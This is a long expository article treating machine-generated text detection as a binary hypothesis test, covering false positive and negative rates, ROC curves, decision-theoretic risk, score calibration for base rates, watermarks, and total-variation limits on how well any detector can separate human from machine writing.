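# Machine-generated text detection as a binary hypothesis test learned from human and machine corpora

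## The decision a detector makes and the texts it learns from

Machine-generated text detection means deciding, from the words of a text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Teachers run detectors on student essays, and platforms and publishers run them on posts and manuscripts. Machine assistance is common enough to explain this demand. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of the peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, were AI-assisted. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) defines the task as binary classification, with a function D(x) that equals 1 when a language model generated the text x and 0 when a human wrote it.

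Many detectors learn this function from examples. A developer collects texts that people wrote and texts that models generated, then fits a rule that separates the two collections. The result is a statistical test that assigns a new text to one of the two sources. It can err by attributing a person's text to a model or a model's text to a person.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an ordinary case in which a biology student hands in an essay, the instructor pastes it into a detector, and the screen shows "98% AI-generated". If the essay has 300 words, the only evidence is those words and whatever the developers extracted beforehand from texts by other people and other models.

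### Tokens, sources and scores

Language models, and most detectors, work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello, world!", which might split into four tokens: two words, a comma and an exclamation mark. A 300-word essay therefore has more than 300 tokens, say 400. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

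A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text:

Q(y₁, …, yₙ) = q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁) × … × q(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model with a fixed prompt and a fixed way of picking tokens is thus a text source, meaning a probability distribution over texts. Q usually denotes this machine source. Human writing is also treated as a distribution, P, which gives the frequencies with which people in a given setting would produce each possible text, although nobody can write P down.

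A score S(Y) is a number computed from the text Y that is higher when the text looks more machine-made. The detector flags the text when the score exceeds a threshold c. The 98% on the instructor's screen is such a score, and Schnell lists several things it might mean: the probability that the essay came from a machine, the estimated share of AI-like sentences, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw model output rescaled to look like a probability. Of these, the instructor needs the probability, but nobody can compute it without assuming how common machine-written essays are in that class.

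### The formal setup

Information theorists have a compact statement of the problem. Zhou, Tan and Motani (2018), in *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification*, start from two training sequences, each from a different unknown distribution, and a test sequence that comes from one of the two. With the human source taken first, the ingredients are:

- a human corpus X of N tokens from P
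- a machine corpus X′ of N tokens from Q
- a new text Y of n tokens, from P or from Q
- a rule δ(X, X′, Y) that returns "human" or "machine"

The rule chooses between two hypotheses:

H0: Y comes from P (human)
H1: Y comes from Q (machine)

A neural detector fits this description even though its developer trains it once and doesn't use the corpora again. The network's weights are a function of X and X′, and the score is a function of the weights and Y. The training corpora are usually much larger than the text under test. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) paired 250,000 generated samples with 250,000 excerpts of web text for each GPT-2 setting they studied. Their longest excerpts were 192 tokens, so at that length N is at most 48 million and n is 192.

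Zhou, Tan and Motani also assume that every token is an independent draw from its source. This assumption makes exact theorems possible, but tokens in real prose depend on one another, so the theorems may not fully hold for essays.

### Two errors and the curve between them

With "human" as the null hypothesis, a false positive is a human text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a machine text that it passes. For a score S and a threshold c:

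- false positive rate: FPR(c) = probability that S(Y) > c when Y comes from P
- true positive rate: TPR(c) = probability that S(Y) > c when Y comes from Q
- false negative rate: FNR(c) = 1 − TPR(c)

Statisticians call the FPR the type I error and the TPR the power. The labels and the null hypothesis vary between papers. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) labels machine text 0 and human text 1. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes "machine" the null hypothesis in its test on several texts, which swaps the two types of error.

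A worked example comes from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues. They ran their detector on 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID, a public benchmark whose texts played no part in the training. They set the threshold three times, aiming at an FPR of 1%, 5% and 10%. Their published rates translate into these counts:

| Target FPR | Human texts flagged | Human texts passed | Machine texts flagged | Machine texts passed | FPR | TPR | FNR |
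|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 1,986 | 900 | 1,100 | 0.7% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 5% | 100 | 1,900 | 1,560 | 440 | 5.0% | 78.0% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 254 | 1,746 | 1,812 | 188 | 12.7% | 90.6% | 9.4% |

The three rows use the same detector and texts and differ only in c. Lowering c catches more machine texts but also wrongly flags more human texts. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible c gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which for this detector passes through (0.007, 0.450), (0.050, 0.780) and (0.127, 0.906). A rule that flagged texts at random, with any fixed probability, would lie on the diagonal where TPR equals FPR.

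The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.954 on RAID for a detector that missed more than half of the machine texts at the strictest threshold. An instructor who wants almost no false accusations needs a threshold at the far left of the curve, and AUROC gives little idea of what share of machine texts the detector catches there.

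Zhou, Tan and Motani average the error probabilities over the training corpora as well as the new text, since a different sample of training texts would have produced a different rule. But an FPR measured in practice applies to one detector, trained on one pair of corpora.

### What "human" and "machine" cover

Schnell objects that there is no single distribution of human writing. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language do not write from one stable source. Helm and colleagues note that "human" may mean one person, a group, or a standard procedure that many people follow, and that a machine can be undetectable against one of these and easy to detect against another. Any P that a detector learns from is therefore a mixture of writers, in proportions that the corpus fixes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built theirs from 18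 datasets in eight domains, among them legislation, patient notes, news and user reviews. They kept only datasets from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that they could trust the "human" label. As a result, their P contains no writing from people already used to reading and using chatbots.

The machine source is just as mixed. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues define Q as a mixture over language models, and they built their machine corpus from the output of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Prompts matter too. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) gave the same models the same Russian-language tasks with differently worded instructions and scored the results with four procedures. The change of wording shifted three scores in one direction and the fourth, from a language model acting as judge, in the other.

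A detector's accuracy also depends on the rule used to pick tokens. Ippolito and colleagues trained separate classifiers for three rules, all applied to GPT-2. On 192-token texts that began with one word of human prose, accuracy was 88% when GPT-2 sampled only from its 40 most likely tokens and 79% when it sampled from all tokens. Restricting the choice makes common words appear too often, which a classifier can easily detect.

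A learned rule separates the two corpora by whatever differs between them, and authorship may be only one of those differences. Kirichenko tested how well a document's source alone (the site or generation channel it came from) predicted its label, and found a median AUROC of 1.0000. When source predicts the label this well, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising where texts came from.

Ippolito and colleagues tried to close this gap by taking their human excerpts from the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 had learned from. A simple detector based on word-likelihood ranks, for which earlier researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.87, then scored only 0.52 to 0.56. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the difference to the human texts in the earlier comparison, which were children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles. The lower scores are probably the better measure of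 how well that detector recognizes machine-generated text.

The labels "human" and "machine" need definitions. Schnell writes Z for a document's full history, including drafts, prompts and revisions, and treats the label as the output of some rule g(Z). Different rules are defensible. "Machine" could mean that a model wrote any of the final text, that it wrote most of it, or that it supplied the argument. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, separate ideas from prose, which gives four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. In their benchmarks, they count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing.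 Desai and colleagues left Pangram's results on these edited texts out of their comparison, because a disagreement could just as easily come from the difference in definitions as from a mistake.

Developers build these choices into their corpora, sometimes without much comment. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues generated their machine texts by having models rewrite, polish, expand or summarise the human ones, so much of their Q is human ideas in machine prose. If a person and a model write a text together in some other way, it comes from neither P nor Q, so both hypotheses are false, but the detector still returns one of its two answers.

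### More tokens or more texts

Claims that detection improves with "more data" can refer to two quite different things. One is a longer text: the instructor gets an essay of 1,200 words where before there were 300, and n grows. The other is several texts from one author or account, and the number of texts, k, grows while each keeps its length. (A bigger training corpus, N, is a separate matter again. It improves the rule and adds nothing to the evidence about the essay in hand.)

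Chakraborty and colleagues argue for detection mainly with the second kind. Their example is a Twitter account with many posts, all from a person or all from a bot. They prove that even a weak difference between the sources is enough to tell them apart reliably, given enough independent posts. In one experiment, the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. But they use the same symbol for the number of samples and the number of sentences, and present the result as support for longer sequences as well.

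The two cases differ in how independent the observations are. Tokens within an essay depend heavily on the tokens before them, so four times the length does not necessarily provide four times the evidence. Separate posts look closer to independent draws, and for a bot with fixed settings they may be. The assumption is weaker for a human account. If P is a mixture of many writers, then k posts by one person are k draws from that person's own distribution rather than from P. If that person's habits lie closer to Q than to the human average, each added post will make them look more machine-like and the detector more confident in the wrong verdict.

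### Watermarks and training-free scores

A watermark test doesn't need a pair of labelled corpora, because it relies on a signal that the generator embeds in the text. Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a language of only two tokens, 0 and 1. At each step, a secret key determines a number ζ that behaves like a random draw between 0 and 1. The model outputs 0 if ζ is no larger than the probability it gives to 0, and outputs 1 otherwise. Averaged over ζ, the tokens keep their original probabilities, so a reader without the key doesn't notice the watermark.

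A verifier with the key recalculates every ζ and adds up (2w − 1)(2ζ − 1) over the n tokens w. A person writing without the key produces tokens unrelated to ζ, so each term is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever the person writes, and the sum stays near zero. If the model watermarks its output and finds both tokens equally likely, each term averages ½ and the sum grows to about n/2. When the model is certain of the next token, ζ cannot affect the choice and the signal vanishes.

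With a watermark, the verifier knows in advance how the score behaves on human text and can calculate the FPR of any threshold without collecting human essays. But H1 narrows to "a model with this watermark wrote the text", so output from every other model passes as human. Wider marking would reduce that gap. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to the marking duties in the EU's AI Act, covers text as well as images and sound. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

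Training-free detectors work on unmarked text and take their score from an existing language model. The simplest one that Helm and colleagues describe is the average log-probability of the tokens,

S(Y) = (1/n) × Σ log q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

on the reasoning that models tend to choose tokens that models find likely. Building this score takes no labelled examples. Choosing c does, since nothing in the formula reveals how high human essays tend to score, and a developer has to find that out from human essays.

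Desai and colleagues tested a newer version of the approach, in which a general-purpose model is prompted to estimate how much of a text is AI-generated. At a false positive rate of about 0.01% on English human texts, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Pangram 4.1, which was trained on labelled corpora, caught the same share.

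## How the two kinds of error are combined into one risk

A stricter threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. To call one threshold better than another, a user has to decide how bad each error is and how often each kind of text turns up. Decision theory puts these judgements into a single number, the risk, which is the average cost of the detector's mistakes per text:

R = (1 − q) × c_FP × FPR + q × c_FN × FNR

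Here q is the share of machine texts among those the detector will check, c_FP is the cost of flagging a human text, and c_FN is the cost of passing a machine text. Suppose 5% of essays are machine-made, both costs are 1, and the detector has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%. Then R = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0145, or 145 mistakes in 10,000 essays.

The harm from each kind of error need not be financial, and it differs greatly between uses. Helm and colleagues contrast a website, which doesn't want to annoy real customers by treating them as bots, with a government agency, which mainly wants to keep out fraud. Sometimes both errors are serious. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) studies social media posts during disasters, where an undetected fake plea for rescue could send boats to the wrong place and a false positive could suppress a real plea.

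Correct decisions can also incur a loss, since even a correct flag may lead to a hearing. In that case, c_FP is the loss from flagging a human text minus the loss from passing it, and c_FN is the loss from passing a machine text minus the loss from flagging it.

### The rule with the lowest risk

Let F be the set of texts that a detector flags. Its FPR is the sum of P(y) over all texts y in F, and its FNR is one minus the sum of Q(y) over the same texts. Substituting both into the risk gives

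R = q c_FN + Σ [(1 − q) c_FP P(y) − q c_FN Q(y)], summed over y in F

The first term is the risk of flagging nothing. Each text added to F changes the risk by the amount in its bracket, so the best F contains the texts whose bracket is negative. The rule is therefore to flag y when

Q(y) / P(y) > (1 − q) c_FP / (q c_FN)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is a constant that doesn't depend on the text. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) derives the same test for any pair of known sources. If the two errors are weighted equally and half of all texts are machine-made, the constant is 1. If 5% are machine-made and the weights stay equal, the constant is 19, so flagging a text lowers the risk only when the text is more than 19 times as probable under the machine source as under the human source.

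The same rule can be written as a threshold on the probability that a machine wrote y, given its words. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) gives this threshold as c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). If the two errors are equally bad, the detector flags y when the probability is above 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed machine text, the probability must be above 90%. The probability still depends on q.

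### Rare machine texts and wrong flags

An instructor who sees a flag wants to know how often such flags are correct, which depends heavily on q. The table shows results for one detector, with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%, on three batches of 10,000 essays.

| Share of machine essays | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
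| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector is equally good in all three batches. In the last batch, human essays outnumber machine essays by 99 to 1, so even if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the human essays, it flags more human essays than machine essays.

A detector that flags human text more often does much worse. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) ran public detectors on Kazakh texts published before ChatGPT existed. One detector, from Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of the human passages. If 5% of submissions were machine-generated, 93% of the submissions it flagged would be human-written.

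### How the cost of a false accusation moves the threshold

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tried three thresholds on the RAID benchmark, aimed at an FPR of 1%, 5% and 10%. The next table, where these are labelled strict, middle and loose, shows how c_FP affects the total cost of the mistakes in 10,000 texts. It uses their measured error rates and sets c_FN to 1.

| Machine share | c_FP | Flag nothing | Strict | Middle | Loose | Cheapest |
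|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 2,785 | 1,350 | 1,105 | Loose |
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 2,925 | 2,350 | 3,645 | Middle |
| 50% | 20 | 5,000 | 3,450 | 6,100 | 13,170 | Strict |
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 | 6,250 | 26,100 | 63,970 | Flag nothing |
| 5% | 1 | 500 | 342 | 585 | 1,254 | Strict |
| 5% | 5 | 500 | 608 | 2,485 | 6,080 | Flag nothing |

As c_FP rises, the best of the three published thresholds becomes stricter, until leaving the detector off gives a lower risk than using any of them. When 5% of texts are machine-generated, this happens once a false accusation is about 3.4 times as bad as a miss. An even stricter threshold might still be worth using, but we can't tell from the three published points.

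### Bayes, Neyman-Pearson and minimax

The Bayes criterion is to choose the threshold with the lowest R. It suits a user who handles many texts and can roughly estimate q and the harm from each kind of error, such as a shop that removes fake reviews. *DACTYL* (2025), a benchmark of machine texts, points out that a fake one-star review can damage a seller's reputation, so a shop may accept more false positives than a school.

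Feng and colleagues object that costs are often unknown and sometimes "immoral" to assign. It is hard to say how many missed machine-made essays equal one wrongly accused student. One workaround they mention is to give errors on the rarer class more weight, in inverse proportion to its size. This would be a poor choice for detection, because if 5% of essays are machine-made, it would treat a missed essay as 19 times worse than a false accusation.

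The Neyman-Pearson criterion requires neither q nor the costs. The user sets a cap on the FPR and chooses the rule with the highest TPR under that cap. This suits universities and journals, which can more easily agree on a tolerable rate of false accusations than on the cost of one. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applies the criterion to scientific abstracts, setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of human-written abstracts so that about 1% of them score above it. As *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains, a rule learned from samples can stay under such a cap only with high probability.

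A cap still implies a judgement about the relative weight of the two errors. If 5% of texts are machine-generated, moving the detector of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 165 more machine texts per 10,000 texts and flags about 409 more human ones. That is roughly two and a half new false accusations for each new catch, so the move is worthwhile only if a false accusation has less than 0.4 times the weight of a miss. Few universities that accept a 5% cap would agree with that weighting. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the general conversion between the ROC curve and the lowest risk at every q, so anyone who has chosen a cap can work out the weights it implies.

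Minimax is for a user who fears the worst value of q. For a fixed detector the risk is a straight line in q, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes. It runs from c_FP × FPR, when every text is human, to c_FN × FNR, when every text is machine-made. The worst case is whichever end is higher. Tightening or loosening the threshold until

c_FP × FPR = c_FN × FNR

makes the line flat, and the risk is then the same for every q. Lockhart (2001), in *Hypothesis Testing and Decision Theory*, gives this condition for the minimax test. Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture slides on detection, describes the situation it guards against: an opponent who knows the user's detector and picks q to do the most damage. The disaster posts come close to this, since an attacker decides how many fakes to send.

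Minimax is overly cautious in an ordinary classroom. If both kinds of error count equally, it would set the threshold of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' detector where the two error rates are equal, at a little over 11% by interpolation between the middle and loose thresholds. If 5% of essays are machine-written, the detector would then make more than twice as many mistakes as flagging nothing. Without an opponent, a rough estimate of q is probably more useful than protection against every possible q.

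### The statistical Turing test

Helm and colleagues use risk to compare language models with one another. Their baseline is a chance-level classifier, which ignores the text and answers "machine" with probability q. They call a model τ-undetectable if

1 − R* / R_chance ≤ τ,

where R* is the lowest risk within a chosen set of detectors. If τ is close to 0, even the best detector in the set barely improves on guessing, and the model passes what they call a statistical Turing test. Despite the name, a higher measured value means that the model is easier to detect.

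Helm and colleagues measured it on 100 human and 100 machine texts from each of four collections: Wikipedia introductions, BBC news, short stories and medical answers. They set q to 0.5 and both costs to 1, so the chance-level risk was 0.5 and a measured value v corresponds to an error rate of (1 − v)/2. With the average log-probability of the tokens as the score, the values on Wikipedia introductions were 0.96 for GPT-3 (2% error) and 0.60 for GPT-4 (20% error). On medical answers they were 0.60 (20% error) and 0.31 (about 35% error). Helm and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's writing was still distinguishable in bulk, but they advised against judging individual texts this way. The figures date from 2023 and use probabilities from GPT-2, so they are weak evidence about today's models or detectors.

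The definition works well when human and machine texts are equally common, but badly otherwise. If both errors have equal costs and q is 5%, the chance-level classifier has a risk of 2q(1 − q) = 9.5%, while flagging nothing has a risk of 5%. A model whose texts were exactly like human ones would therefore get a value of 1 − 0.05/0.095 = 0.47 and appear fairly detectable. Dividing instead by the risk of the better constant answer, flagging everything or flagging nothing, would fix this. That risk is the smaller of (1 − q)c_FP and q c_FN.

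### Why training minimises a substitute

Computing the true risk would require knowing P and Q, which nobody does. A developer can instead count mistakes on the labelled corpora. The empirical risk replaces the two error rates in the formula for R with the share of human training texts flagged and the share of machine training texts passed.

Minimising that count directly is computationally hard. Most small changes to a neural network's weights flip no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. *Supervised Classification* (2017) describes the usual remedy, a smooth loss that is never below the count of mistakes, so reducing the loss also limits the number of mistakes.

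For detectors, this substitute is usually cross-entropy. If the network outputs a score s between 0 and 1, the loss is −log s for a machine text and −log(1 − s) for a human one. With logarithms to base 2, a human text that scores 0.51 has a loss of 1.03, and one that scores 0.99 has a loss of 6.64. At a threshold of 0.5, each counts as one mistake. Cross-entropy also falls if the first score drops to 0.50 or the second to 0.98, which gives training a direction in which to adjust the scores.

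Suppose that a fraction η of the training texts with certain features are machine-made, and that the detector gives every text with those features the score s. Their average loss is −η log s − (1 − η) log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = η. With ideal training, the score therefore equals the probability that a text with those features is machine-made, given the mix of texts in the corpora. Thresholding that probability at the right level gives the rule with the lowest risk. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves bounds on the error rate that a small cross-entropy guarantees when training is restricted to a family of functions, such as neural networks. Earlier theory covered only the case where training can choose any function.

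Standard cross-entropy does not include the error costs c_FP and c_FN. A developer can build them into training or apply them afterwards through the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends using the threshold for the methods he examined, Bayesian and decision tree learning, because changing the balance of training examples had little effect on the classifiers they produced.

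### Correcting a score for the real share

Developers often train on equal numbers of human and machine texts, while the classes or journals that use the detector may have far fewer machine texts. Elkan proves how to convert the probability. For a score s from balanced corpora, the corrected probability is

s′ = q s / [q s + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

The correction multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) by q/(1 − q). If the instructor's "98% AI-generated" score is a sound probability from balanced corpora, it becomes 72% when 5% of essays are machine-made and 33% when 1% are. The instructor can reach the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold. At q = 5%, the right threshold on the balanced score is 0.95 rather than 0.5 if a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, and about 0.995 if a false accusation is ten times as bad.

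The correction assumes that the share of machine texts has changed but that human and machine texts each look as they did in training. It also requires the detector's scores to be probabilities. Many detectors' scores aren't, judging by the false positive rates in *Who Writes What* (2025). At a threshold of 0.5 on the RAID benchmark, the detector RADAR flagged 3.5% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2%, and GLTR flagged 99.3%.

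Someone must also supply q. One old method works backwards from the share of texts flagged, f:

q = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% flags 5.45% of a batch, the estimated share of machine texts is 5%. If the FPR on that batch is really 2%, the estimate falls to 3.9%, so a small error in the FPR can change the estimate a lot when machine texts are rare.

A second method, described in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), uses the scores themselves. It starts from the training share, corrects every score for it, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new share, and repeats until the share settles. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that convergence to the true share depends on fully calibrated scores. Neither method is likely to give a dependable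 q for an instructor with 30 essays and a commercial detector's percentage.

### Good accuracy and AUROC with a bad risk

Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, is one minus the risk with equal costs and with q set to the machine share of the test collection. In use, the costs and the machine share can be very different. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, tested detectors on 1,199 human and 3,597 machine-written news articles. When trained on one dataset, the RoBERTa network caught nearly all the machine-written articles but flagged 43% of the human ones. When trained on a more varied dataset, it caught 48% and flagged one human article. Accuracy works out at about 89% for the first version and 61% for the second. If 5% of articles were machine-written, the same error rates would give accuracies of about 59% and 97%.

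AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of human and machine texts, but it doesn't measure how well a detector performs at a particular threshold. Ozaman trained a detector on Kazakh texts and measured an AUROC of 0.998. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught essentially all machine passages from the generators used in training, but also flagged 7.6% of human ones. Its accuracy was about 96% on a test set of 1,530 human and 1,274 machine passages. But if only 5% of texts were machine-generated and both kinds of error were weighted equally, its risk at that threshold would be 7.2%, higher than the 5% risk of flagging nothing, and about six in ten flags would be wrong. A better threshold would greatly reduce this risk.

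Even with a well-placed threshold, a detector with a high AUROC can miss much of the machine text at a low FPR, because FPRs below 1% span only one hundredth of the ROC graph's width. A detector that caught no machine text at FPRs below 1% and all of it at higher FPRs would still have an AUROC of 0.99. In a less extreme case from *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of direct and rewritten machine text, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.874 on human texts that a model had rewritten, but caught only 30.8% of them at an FPR of 1%.

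The ranking of two detectors can also depend on the metric. On text that models wrote directly, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983). At an FPR of 1%, however, Binoculars detected 93.5% of this text and Fast-DetectGPT 91.2%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends a low FPR for users who want to detect any AI involvement. For those who only want to find texts with a large AI-written part, it recommends a high AUROC or F1 (a score that combines TPR with the share of correct flags), though they still have to choose a threshold.

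## The lowest error any detector could reach if both text sources were fully known

A detector that could look up the exact probability of any text under the human source P and the machine source Q would need no training corpora, and no other detector could have a lower error. It would still make mistakes, because some texts could come from either source. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that this remaining error makes detection impossible in principle, while others have argued that detection is nearly always possible.

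### Le Cam's bound

Let F again be the set of texts that a detector flags. Its FPR is P(F), the probability of F under the human source, and its TPR is Q(F). Therefore

FPR + FNR = P(F) + 1 − Q(F) = 1 − [Q(F) − P(F)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any set of texts, so the bracket cannot exceed TV. This gives Le Cam's bound:

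FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − TV

The likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1 flags every text for which Q(y) is at least P(y). It has the lowest risk when the two errors carry equal weight overall, so it also has the lowest FPR + FNR. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that it meets the bound for every pair of sources.

A world with only four possible essays shows the arithmetic.

| Essay | P (human) | Q (machine) | Q / P | Smaller of the two |
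|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 |

The test flags C and D, and its FPR and FNR are both 0.3. TV is (0.3 − 0.2) + (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.4, so the two error rates add up to 0.6, which is exactly 1 − TV. The last column also adds up to 0.6. Schnell calls this sum the overlap of the two sources and derives the lowest average error from it. If half of all texts are machine-made, that error is ½(1 − TV), here 30%. Zero error requires TV = 1, which means that no text can come from both sources.

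TV alone determines the lowest error only when the two kinds of error have equal weight overall. If 5% of essays are machine-made and the two errors are equally bad, the likelihood-ratio threshold rises from 1 to 19. None of the four essays comes close to that, so the best detector flags nothing and has a risk of 5%. Suppose another pair of sources has the same TV of 0.4, but no person would ever write 40% of the machine essays. A detector can flag those without flagging any human essays, which lowers the risk to 3%.

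### A ceiling on AUROC

Le Cam's bound can also be written as TPR ≤ FPR + TV. No ROC curve can therefore rise above a line parallel to the diagonal and TV higher. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the area. The line reaches a TPR of 1 at an FPR of 1 − TV, so it cuts off a triangle of area (1 − TV)²/2 in the top left corner of the graph. What remains is the ceiling:

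AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine text distributions is 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, because the true positive rate minus the false positive rate can never exceed TV.

By the same inequality, the TPR minus the FPR of any detector is a lower bound on TV. For the RAID texts of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, the loosest threshold gives a lower bound of 0.906 − 0.127 ≈ 0.78, apart from sampling error.

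Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that the true total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is close to 1 for almost any model. Software picks tokens with a pseudorandom number generator started from a number called the seed. With a fixed prompt and a 64-bit seed, a model can produce at most 2⁶⁴ texts, a tiny fraction of all possible essays, and a person would almost never write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could exploit this only by searching for the seed, which would take far too long. They prove that the upper bound on detector performance still holds, with a negligible correction, for every detector that runs in polynomial time, if TV is measured between human text and the text the model would produce if its random choices were truly random.

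### Two pairs of sources with the same TV

Sadasivan and colleagues also show that their ceiling cannot be lowered in general. For any human source, they construct a machine source and a detector whose AUROC equals the ceiling. Chakraborty and colleagues respond that no special construction is necessary because the likelihood-ratio test is optimal for every pair of sources, but they then mistakenly treat the ceiling as the best detector's AUROC. The test's ROC curve always touches the line TPR = FPR + TV at a threshold of 1, but it can fall well below the line at other thresholds.

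Two invented pairs of human and machine sources show the extremes of how a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 can arise. In the "separate texts" pair, 10% of machine texts are ones no person would write, 10% of human texts are ones the model would never write, and the other 90% follow the same distribution under both sources. In the "two coins" pair, the sources differ only in how often they show one habit, such as opening with a question, which occurs in 45% of human texts and 55% of machine texts.

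| | Separate texts | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC on one text | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| Best TPR on one text at an FPR of 1% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Chernoff information | 0.105 | 0.0050 |
| Texts needed for FPR + FNR of 5% | 29 | about 380 |

The first pair reaches the ceiling. The second has the lowest AUROC an optimal detector can have at this TV, ½ + TV/2. Its ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at (0.45, 0.55). Other pairs lie in between. For example, if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the best AUROC is about 0.57.

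All of these AUROCs are poor, but the pairs differ greatly at a low FPR. With the first pair, an instructor could catch one machine essay in ten without ever flagging a human-written one, whereas with the second, almost every flag at an FPR of 1% would be little better than a guess. TV alone is therefore a poor guide to performance at the strict thresholds that matter most in schools.

### Many independent texts

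Chakraborty and colleagues answer the ceiling with their case of several texts from one account. If k texts all come from the same source and are independent, Le Cam's bound applies to the whole collection, with the TV between the two possible collections, TVₖ, in place of TV. This distance can only grow with k. As long as the two sources differ at all, it approaches 1 exponentially:

1 − TVₖ = exp(−kC + o(k))

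Here o(k) stands for terms that grow more slowly than k, and C is the Chernoff information,

C = −log of the smallest value of Σ P(y)ᵃ Q(y)¹⁻ᵃ over all a from 0 to 1

C measures how quickly the sum of the two errors falls. For the separate texts, the sum in the formula is 0.9 for every a strictly between 0 and 1, so C = −log 0.9 = 0.105. For the two coins, the smallest value of the sum in the formula is 0.995, so C is 0.0050, about one twentieth as large.

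Chakraborty and colleagues then estimate how many texts are enough. By the definition of TV, some set of texts is more probable under Q than under P by TV. The detector counts how many of the k texts fall into this set and answers "machine" if the count exceeds the midpoint between the two expected counts. By a standard bound on such counts, the probability of each type of error is at most exp(−k TV²/2). The required k is therefore on the order of 1/TV² times a logarithm that depends on the target.

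At TV = 0.1, this argument guarantees a summed error of 5% with 738 texts. The two invented pairs need fewer:

- **Separate texts.** The detector is stuck only when all k texts come from the shared 90%, so the summed error is 0.9ᵏ. It first falls below 5% at k = 29.
- **Two coins.** The detector counts how many texts show the habit and goes with the majority. The two distributions of the count separate slowly, and the summed error reaches 5% at about 380 texts.

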